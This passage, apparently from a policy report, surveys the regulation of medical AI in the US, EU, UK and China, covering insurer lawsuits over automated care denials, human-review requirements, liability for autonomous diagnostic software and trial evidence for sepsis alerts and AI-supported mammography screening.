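That guidance addressed a practice alleged in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict, which estimates how many days of nursing-home or rehabilitation care a patient will need by comparing the patient with earlier ones. In November 2023 the families of two deceased members sued, alleging that the company stopped paying when the predicted days ran out, against the advice of the patients' doctors. They also alleged that only about 0.2% of members appealed, and that those who did won more than 90% of the time. UnitedHealth says nH Predict is a guide for planning care and does not make coverage decisions.

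The complaint treats 90% as the program's error rate, but the figure covers only denials that patients appealed. If 10,000 patients received denials and 0.2% appealed, there would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so those reversals are weak evidence about the other 9,980 denials. Still, people who reviewed the appealed denials usually disagreed with them, which is a reason to examine the rest.

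In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The judge let the breach-of-contract claims proceed, partly because the plan's documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

In October 2024, a US Senate subcommittee reported, based on company records, that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. The timing fits the families' account but does not prove that software caused the rise.

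#### Medicare's WISeR model

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 CMS began a six-year test of it, called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The test covers services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees.

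A doctor's office sends its prior authorisation request to a technology company that CMS has chosen for the region. The company's software checks the patient's records against Medicare's existing coverage rules. If the request meets them, the company can approve it quickly. If it does not, only a licensed clinician may refuse it. The doctor may revise and resubmit a refused request. A doctor may also skip prior authorisation, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

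WISeR thus has the same asymmetry as SB 1120. But under WISeR, CMS pays each company a share of the spending that its reviews avert, adjusted for quality, so the clinician who confirms a refusal works for a company that earns more from refusals. A Medicare Advantage plan has a similar incentive, since it keeps much of what it does not spend.

### Europe's conditions on autonomy

#### Data protection

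Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or similarly significant effects. A decision to treat someone or send them home untreated would often have such effects.

The right has exceptions for fully automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. A decision based on health data is lawful only if the person explicitly consents or the decision is necessary for a substantial public interest that the law recognises. A hospital that lets a program clear X-rays would therefore probably need the patient's consent or a suitable law. In most of these cases, the patient can still demand that a human step in and can contest the result.

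Article 22 may still apply to a company that only produces a score and leaves the decision to someone else. The EU Court of Justice ruled on this in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the applicant a low score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had decided. The court ruled that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would have no duty to.

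The ruling concerned contracts, so its application to medicine is an inference. But if an insurer's staff routinely followed a program's prediction of how long a patient needs care, the prediction would count as a decision under the same reasoning, even if a person signed the letter. On this point, European law judges human involvement by how much it influences the outcome.

#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies medical software as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. It also classifies certain uses as high-risk whether or not that requirement applies, including emergency triage, determining eligibility for public health services, pricing health insurance, and several uses in education.

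Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it. The article does not generally require a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must verify a result before anyone acts on it. A hospital could meet Article 14 with a program that acts alone, provided that a trained person monitors it and has the authority to intervene.

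Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that harms their health, safety or rights, but it covers only systems on the act's list of high-risk uses. A patient whom an AI triage system sends to the back of the queue could demand an explanation. Most diagnostic software is not on the list because it is classed as high-risk through device law, so a patient whom a diagnostic program wrongly clears often could not use this article.

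These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses and from August 2027 for medical devices. Amendments in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

#### Medical devices

Until then, the Medical Device Regulation remains the main control on autonomous medical software in the EU. Its Rule 11 classifies software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment according to the worst harm a wrong decision could cause.

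| Possible result of a wrong decision | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Serious deterioration or an operation | IIb |
| Less serious harm | IIa |

All three classes require assessment by an outside body. Rule 11 does not distinguish between software that advises a doctor and software that acts alone, whereas the American exclusion for decision support depends partly on whether a clinician can check the advice. A separate rule puts closed-loop systems, such as automated insulin delivery, in Class III. An autonomous product can therefore reach European patients if its maker has enough evidence for its level of risk, as ChestLink did in Class IIb and DERM did in Class III.

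### The United Kingdom and China

The UK loosened its version of the GDPR in February 2026. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may make most significant decisions automatically if they inform people and let them contest the result. The old restriction still applies to decisions based on health data. The act defines an automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so adding a nominal reviewer does not exempt a decision from the rules.

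Under British device law, which still derives from older EU directives, makers can place some medical software in the lowest risk class and certify it themselves. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) plans to move much of this software into higher classes. In September 2025 it set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, under the ophthalmologist Alastair Denniston, to recommend a new framework. The commission sought evidence on whether current rules are adequate, how to keep checking products after launch, and how to divide responsibility between makers, health services and clinicians.

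China comes closest to banning the kind of service Utah is testing. The National Health Commission's 2022 rules for online medical care require the doctor who sees the patient to write the prescription personally, and forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically. They also forbid AI software from replacing a doctor in providing care. The rules were a response to online clinics that also sell drugs, where an automatic prescription can become a formality before a sale. Chinese policy otherwise encourages hospitals to adopt AI that assists doctors.

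### Whether a signature is enough

A clinician who signed 300 AI decisions in an eight-hour shift would have an average of 96 seconds for each. That may be enough time to renew a prescription for a familiar tablet, but it is hardly enough to read the history of a patient who has spent a month in hospital.

In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program had flagged mismatches between diagnoses and tests, and doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna replied that the program was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it sped up payment for routine tests.

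| Law | What the human must do | Would fast mass signing comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois and Vermont, treatment plans | Review and approve | Doubtful, but neither law defines a review |
| Colorado, therapeutic conversations | Take part live | No |
| California AB 1979, July text | Keep the ability to use independent judgement | Possibly, unless the workload removes that ability |
| California SB 1120 | Consider the patient's history and the provider's recommendation | Not at 1.2 seconds; at 96 it depends on the case |
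| Nebraska, insurers | Add some basis besides AI | Possibly |
| GDPR Article 22 | Have real influence on the decision | No, if the signature is a formality |
| China, online prescriptions | Write the prescription personally | No, because AI may not generate it |

European data protection authorities give the most direct guidance on human involvement. Their guidelines require it to be more than "a token gesture" and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. SB 1120 is also fairly demanding because it specifies what the reviewer must consider. An inspector could check those requirements against the insurer's logs to see whether the reviewer opened the patient's record.

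None of these laws sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per shift. Colorado's rule still limits volume, because a therapist can take part in only a limited number of conversations. Under the other laws, a regulator would have to infer the quality of review from logs of time spent, records opened and decisions overturned. Even a reviewer with enough time may miss the software's errors.

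### Protection and access

In a statement from his office, Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the vetoed SB 903, argued that AI can be a professional's tool but "cannot be the professional itself". A licensed therapist is trained, owes the client confidentiality and can lose their licence, none of which generally applies to a chatbot company. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026) also cites tragic outcomes among people who took therapeutic advice from companion chatbots. Professional bodies campaigned for several of these laws. They know the dangers well, but they also represent people whose work AI might replace. NASW-NV's *AI regulation in Nevada*, from the state's social workers, presents the law there as protecting both the public and the profession.

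Opponents answer that people without access to an AI therapist often have no therapist at all. The law firm Reed Smith notes that much of California's population lives in areas with too few mental health providers. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada may have prematurely denied its residents a safe and effective treatment. A 2025 trial at Dartmouth College with 210 adults provides some evidence that such a treatment is possible. People who used a purpose-built chatbot called Therabot for four weeks had a larger fall in symptoms of depression than people on a waiting list. Researchers monitored the conversations for safety, so the trial does not show how the chatbot would perform unsupervised.

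The objection is strongest against laws like Nevada's, which restrict purpose-built therapy software more clearly than the general chatbots that distressed people already use. A person who cannot get a tested product may turn to an untested one. Vermont's exception for apps that a professional recommends reduces this risk, but it does not help people who have no professional to consult.

In a related argument against AB 1979, the California Hospital Association wrote that AI saves lives by detecting cancer and patient deterioration earlier (Farouk, 2026, *AB 1979 (Bonta)*). That argument applied better to the May version of the bill than to the signed law, which appears to focus on preserving clinicians' judgement.

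The objection that reserving decisions for people limits access to care is weaker against the payment laws, because they let software approve care and slow down only refusals. Insurers must pay for more reviewers, and may eventually raise premiums to cover the cost.

### Federal action against state AI laws

In 2025 Congress considered blocking state AI laws for ten years, but the proposal failed, and Illinois passed its therapy law soon afterwards (Digital Health Insights, *New Illinois law prevents AI from becoming your new therapist*, 2025). That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and advisers to draft a federal law overriding them. The order exempts some subjects from that draft, such as child safety, but does not list medicine.

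An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. To override one, the federal government would have to persuade a court that it conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law, or persuade Congress to pass a new law. Therapy laws may be harder to challenge than general AI laws because states have long licensed health professionals. Colorado, Vermont and California enacted their 2026 laws after the order. The White House has continued to favour self-regulation, which AI executives endorsed at a meeting with Trump in September, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

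Older federal laws limit the state rules on insurers. Medicare law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans with insurance through work. SB 1120 might therefore protect Californians from AI-assisted refusals if their employer bought a policy from an insurer, but not if their employer funds its own plan.

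## Who is liable when an AI decision harms a patient

Laws that reserve a decision for a professional also give an injured patient an obvious person to sue. When software decides alone, the patient may have claims against several parties, and each can blame the others.

Suppose a clinic employee photographs the eyes of a woman with diabetes. An autonomous program reports no more than mild retinopathy and recommends that she return in 12 months, but she has advanced disease. Ten months later she notices dark patches, and treatment comes too late to save most of her sight. She could sue the doctor who ordered the test, the hospital that runs the clinic, the program's maker, and the larger AI company that supplied the image model the program was built on. Who must compensate her is a separate question from whether anyone is morally to blame.

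### The doctor

Malpractice claims usually allege negligence, which a bad outcome alone does not prove. In American and German law, a patient must generally show that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). A doctor breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is roughly what a reasonably careful practitioner would do in the same circumstances.

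If the doctor never saw the photographs, the woman cannot claim that the doctor misread them. She would have to claim a different error, such as that the doctor ordered the test even though she fell outside the program's intended use, or dismissed her complaint of blurred vision because the program had cleared her.

If the doctor looked at the photographs and agreed with the program, the court would ask whether a careful doctor would have spotted the disease. The program's result may help the doctor's defence, but it does not excuse a careless reading.

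A doctor who overruled this "all clear" and referred the patient would have prevented the harm. Overruling the AI leads to a lawsuit in the opposite case, when the program correctly flags the disease and the doctor sends the patient home. The patient's lawyer can then show the jury that the doctor rejected a correct warning.

She must also prove that the delay caused her blindness. Suppose prompt treatment would have given her a 45% chance of keeping her sight, and late treatment gave her 15%. Under the traditional American rule she loses the case, because she would probably have gone blind even with prompt treatment. Some states compensate patients for the lost chance, which would typically entitle her to 30% of full damages.

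### What mock jurors think

American juries usually decide whether a doctor was negligent, so researchers have tested how the public judges such cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories. In each, an AI system recommended either standard or unusual care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed.

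Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with new American participants and added two German groups. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. In the story, a chemotherapy dose harms a cancer patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US public (1,202) | German public (1,358) | German doctors (248) |
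|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care, accepted | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard care, rejected | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Unusual care, accepted | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Unusual care, rejected | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

Doctors who rejected standard advice scored lowest in every group. When the AI recommended unusual care, doctors who accepted it scored about the same as those who rejected it. These ratings give doctors little reason to avoid AI's unusual recommendations for fear of lawsuits, though some legal scholars had expected them to do so.

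Another experiment, on missed diagnoses, is closer to the woman's case. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, such as a brain bleed. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the brain bleed story, but the share of people who sided with the patient varied. It was just over 56% when the story mentioned no AI, half when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

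Telling participants what share of the AI's "all clear" results were wrong helped the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, this information reduced support for the patient from half to a third. The lead researcher, Michael Bernstein, suggests that people otherwise tend to think AI gets everything right.

How radiologists worked with the AI also affected how many people blamed them. In a later experiment by Bernstein's team, the radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of participants blamed a radiologist who had reviewed the scan once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. Reading every scan twice would use up some of the time that AI is supposed to save. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second reading would also protect a radiologist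 when the AI misses the abnormality.

Real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate, so these percentages do not predict verdicts. All of these experiments also asked participants to judge a doctor, so they do not show how jurors would treat a program that acted alone.

### The hospital

A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence, and it can also be negligent itself, for example by buying the program without checking that it works on patients like its own, training the photographer badly, or failing to install updates. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) describes *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, in which the plaintiffs alleged that a hospital had harmed patients by not updating the software on a surgical microscope. Because the software managed administrative functions, they could sue for ordinary negligence rather than malpractice.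 That can help patients, because many states set extra requirements for malpractice claims.

The contract between the hospital and the maker may decide who pays. Some developers use disclaimers that shift liability to users, and Stanford HAI advises hospitals to negotiate terms under which developers bear their fair share. It also warns that patients who feel they were not properly informed about an AI tool can add a claim for breach of informed consent.

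### The maker and the model supplier in the United States

The woman could sue the maker for negligence or under product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries that defective products cause. In a product liability claim, she would not in principle have to prove that the company was careless. But American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, since the rules were developed for physical goods.

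Proving a defect may be harder still. In its trial, IDx-DR missed about 13% of people with the disease, and the FDA authorised it knowing that, so a single miss by a similar program proves little. She would also need to show, for example, that the maker could reasonably have used a safer design, or that the program performed worse on patients like her than the maker had disclosed.

When a patient claims that the maker of a prescription device failed to warn her, the maker can often defeat the claim by showing that it warned her doctor. This defence makes less sense for an autonomous program, because no doctor reviews its result before it reaches the patient.

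Federal law can block a patient's claim under a rule called pre-emption. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval of a device bars most state-law claims about its safety, unless the maker broke FDA requirements. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a device that had only 510(k) clearance. The Court has not ruled on De Novo devices such as IDx-DR. A patient whose insulin pump has premarket approval could therefore have a weaker claim than one whose eye-screening program has only 510(k) clearance, although the pump can do more damage.

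Her claim against the model's supplier is probably the weakest. American law generally holds a component's supplier liable only if the component was defective or the supplier helped integrate it into the product. A general image model is not defective merely because another company used it badly. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) says that American malpractice law generally holds physicians liable for negligence even when AI is involved, while vendors' liability remains limited.

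### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* would give the woman a better claim against the maker. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but if an update or an AI system's continued learning substantially modifies a product, the modified version counts as new.

The directive makes clear that software is a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and a hospital that develops a program for its own use can also count as a manufacturer. Non-commercial open-source software falls outside the directive, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

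The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. The directive makes this easier in stages:

1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the maker does not comply, the court presumes that the program was defective. It also does so if she shows that the program broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury.
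3. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The European Union specifies in the directive's recitals that she does not have to explain how the AI works.
4. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

A program is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts will have to decide how much safety the public can expect from a test that everyone knows misses some cases. Listing the error rate in the instructions does not make an unsafe product safe. If a product's "very purpose is to prevent damage", courts must also consider whether it failed to do so. The law's recitals include a smoke alarm as an example, and the patient's lawyer could argue that a screening program has the same purpose. The maker would reply that no screening test catches every case.

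If a defect in the underlying model made the program defective, the patient could claim the full amount from either the program's maker or the model's supplier. The supplier could avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the program's design or in the maker's instructions. A doctor's mistake would not reduce what the maker owes her, and no contract between the maker and the hospital could limit her claim.

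A maker can also escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time was not enough to discover the defect. Countries may restrict this defence, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) finds that their draft laws already differ on it. Some countries are also late in passing their laws. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) reports that Croatia adopted its law in June, while Austria and Bulgaria still had only drafts in November. Patients in a country that misses the deadline generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company.

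The directive leaves negligence claims against doctors and hospitals to national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October 2026 for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough. But the AI Act does not compensate injured patients, so it cannot replace liability rules.

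### Should the maker carry the liability?

In its 2019 policy, the American Medical Association says that developers of autonomous AI systems are best placed to manage liability for the systems' failures and misdiagnoses, and "must accept this liability", for example by carrying malpractice insurance. Digital Diagnostics, which makes LumineticsCore, accepts liability for the program's output when clinics use it properly. Its founder, Michael Abramoff, counts a system as "autonomous" only if its maker accepts this liability.

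The main argument for the proposal is that the maker controls the program. The maker chooses the training data, decides how readily the program refers patients, and can correct a fault in every clinic at once. A family doctor who cannot read retinal photographs can do none of this. Clinics may also refuse to buy a program if they would have to pay for errors they had no chance to catch.

One objection to holding the maker liable is that clinics affect the result too. If the maker pays for everything, a clinic has less reason to train its photographers or follow up on unusable pictures. Limiting the maker's liability to cases of proper use addresses this, but the parties can then dispute what counts as proper use. Liability may also lead the maker to protect itself by having the program refer many more healthy people, since patients rarely sue over an unnecessary referral. Those referrals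 would take up specialists' time.

The cost of insurance depends on which errors the maker must pay for. In the earlier screening example, the program missed 104 people out of 10,000. If one in 100 of them were owed $500,000 for an injury, compensation would average about $52 per examination, more than the $40.28 national rate for an AI reading in 2023. Paying only when the program performs worse than promised would cost much less, but would leave most of the missed patients with nothing. A general promise to "carry liability" does not specify which of these errors the maker will pay for.

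Either version would be harder for small firms to afford than for large ones. A start-up might be unable to buy insurance, and a bankrupt one could not pay the patient. The EU directive offers limited help by allowing a product's manufacturer to agree not to recover compensation from a small software company that supplied a component. The patient can still sue the small company directly.

### Courts and insurers so far

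Courts have decided little about medical AI. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), one of Stanford HAI's examples, physicians followed the output of heart-screening software that had rated a patient normal, and he later died. The case resembles the woman's, except that physicians were involved. Michelle Mello told Marketplace in June 2026 (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*) that courts had not worked out whether the company behind an AI bears the same responsibility as a doctor, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

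Insurers are moving to exclude AI risks before courts settle who is liable. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in August that insurers were preparing these exclusions. According to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), by November they were spreading through both general liability policies and the professional policies that cover mistakes in a company's services, and most customers had not checked their policies. An AI maker that had promised to pay for its program's errors could find that its insurance did not cover them.

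Other policies do not mention AI, which could lead to disputed claims, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). For example, a malpractice policy written to cover clinicians' negligence might not clearly cover a diagnosis that no clinician made. A few insurers cover AI explicitly, and Doctronic says it has the first malpractice policy of its kind.

Broad exclusions could also affect ordinary care. If a policy excludes any injury "arising out of" AI, an insurer might refuse to pay even when a doctor read the photographs, carelessly agreed with the program and sent the patient home. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Lyons (2026), in *Arising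 Out of AI?*, expects legal fights over the new wording.

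## What trials of clinical decision support have found

Researchers have tested some medical AI on hundreds of thousands of patients. In most of these studies, the software advised a clinician, who made the decision. Companies use such results to argue for software that acts alone, as Doctronic did in Utah. How well the results support that argument depends on the studies' methods.

### What each kind of study can show

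The table runs from the weakest evidence about patients to the strongest.

| Study | What researchers do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective accuracy | Run the software on old records and compare its output with the known diagnoses | Whether it can tell sick patients from healthy ones | Whether its output would have reached anyone in time to help |
| Silent running | Run it on live cases but hide the output | Whether it stays accurate on incomplete, real-time data | How clinicians would respond |
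| Before-and-after | Compare patients treated before and after a clinic switches it on | Whether care or health changed | Whether the software caused the change |
| Randomised trial | Decide by chance who gets the software | Whether the software made a difference | Whether the result holds in other clinics or for newer versions |

In a retrospective study, a sepsis alert may count as a correct prediction even if it appears an hour after a doctor has ordered antibiotics, when it does nothing for the patient. Before-and-after studies can measure what happens to patients, but a hospital that switches on an alert may also train its nurses or change its antibiotic policy in the same months, and either could explain an improvement. Random assignment addresses this because chance tends to spread such differences across both groups.

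Trials of decision support often randomise clinicians or wards instead of patients, because a clinician who learns something from the software may also apply it to patients in the control group. These cluster-randomised trials need more patients, because patients who share a clinician or ward tend to have similar outcomes.

The outcome a trial measures matters as much as its design. A large randomised trial that measures only the quality of clinicians' notes is weak evidence that patients recover faster. Researchers usually report an effect with a 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If the interval for a ratio includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

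### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that makes organs fail, and a leading cause of death in American hospitals. Prompt antibiotics save lives, but the early signs resemble those of many milder illnesses. Many hospitals therefore run software that recalculates each patient's risk every few minutes and alerts staff when it passes a threshold.

Epic Systems, a major supplier of hospital record software, released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. This measure is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5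 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At a typical alert threshold, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of stays.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University published much better results for their Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). At five hospitals, Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the in-hospital death rate was 18.7% lower (confidence interval 9.4% to 27.0%) among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

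This study did not randomize patients, although some writers call it a trial. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study estimated the benefit of answering an alert quickly. Wards that answer quickly may also have more staff or give better care in other ways. Suchi Saria, who led the research, founded a company that sells the technology.

#### Why the results differed

Timing explains part of the gap. The original Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor who already suspected an infection could raise the patient's score by ordering antibiotics. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients 87% of the time overall. The figure fell to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture,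 where chance would give 50%.

TREWS also interrupted staff less often. Its developers took advice from clinicians and designed it to alert only after a sign of organ trouble, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. TREWS raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 hospital visits, or about 7 per 100. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, whereas about 12% of the patients whom Epic's model flagged in Michigan had sepsis. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because a clinician who has just read an alert may be more likely to diagnose sepsis than a researcher applying fixed criteria.

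Staff at the TREWS hospitals entered an evaluation for 89% of alerts, while staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. Nurses and intensive care doctors had helped to design TREWS, and *When the algorithm passes the test* considers this a major reason for its success. But the two systems also differed in their training data, definition of sepsis and hospital support, so it is not known how much each factor contributed.

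#### The revised Epic model

Epic released a rebuilt version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions side by side on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Staff saw only the new version's alerts.

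The new version did better at every site, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Most of this accuracy remained when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, so Epic seems to have largely fixed the timing problem.

To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital had to set the model's alert threshold at 14 on a 100-point scale and another at 37, so a threshold copied from another hospital could work badly. The model's scores are also unreliable in the first hour if there is no blood count yet. At the University of Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for it within that hour and without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues had to exclude them.

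False alerts are also still common. Staff would have to assess between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that the new version had an area under the curve of 0.86 when researchers evaluated it once per hospital stay, but 0.62 when they evaluated every score, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. The model recalculates every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays two days can receive 192 scores. When the model is evaluated by hospital stay, one high score before sepsis begins counts as a success, but nurses have to deal with every alert.

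#### Whether alerts save lives

Wong and colleagues did not measure whether patients did better, and few researchers have. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning alerts in emergency departments, and only three measured more than accuracy. One was a study of TREWS. Another compared patients before and after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced an alert called COMPOSER, and found that deaths among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points (0.3 to 3.5). The third was a cluster-randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% in the other group. The review's evidence for fewer deaths therefore comes from the two studies without random assignment.

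A broader meta-analysis, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts (9% to 29%). It covers alert systems in general, including those that use simple rules, and many of its studies were not randomised.

One of the strongest results comes from an alert that uses no AI. Arabi and colleagues (2024) switched it on ward by ward, in random order, at five Saudi hospitals. It alerted nurses when a patient had at least two of three warning signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower (7% to 23%) with the alert on. A basic rule can apparently save lives if staff act on it, so a good alert system needs more than accurate predictions.

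### Breast screening in Sweden

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need two radiologists. A commercial program scored each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

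According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. Standard screening of 10,000 women takes 20,000 readings. With AI, 9,000 women would need one reading and 1,000 would need two, for a total of 11,000, or 45% fewer. The measured reduction in the trial was 44.2%.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results for 105,915 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard screening. The detection figures in the table come from an earlier analysis of the same women, described in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

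| | AI-supported | Standard | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | Ratio 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | Ratio 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | Significant difference (*p* = 0.031) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | No difference |

The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one. They include tumours that the radiologists missed and fast-growing ones that were not yet visible. If the software had sent mammograms with signs of cancer to a single, less careful reading, interval cancers should have risen.

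MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is not much worse than the old one. The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if the data ruled out a rise in interval cancers of 20% or more. The worst case compatible with the data was a rise of 18%, so it passed. AusDoc's headline goes further than this evidence, because the data are also compatible with no change. The 12% fall amounts to about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI-supported group and 93 in the other.

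The extra detections are better established but harder to interpret. AI-supported screening found about 75 more cancers than standard screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. The other 64 may include slow-growing tumours that would have surfaced later, where women benefit from earlier treatment, and tumours that would never have caused trouble, where treatment is unnecessary. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, the early kind that is more often harmless, which is reassuring. Gommers and colleagues had funding from Swedish cancer charities, regional cancer centres and the government.

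Studies of routine use elsewhere had similar results. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women after clinics introduced AI, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and almost the same share of women in each group had to return for more tests. Neither study was randomised. In Germany the radiologists chose when to use the AI, so they may have used it for different kinds of cases.

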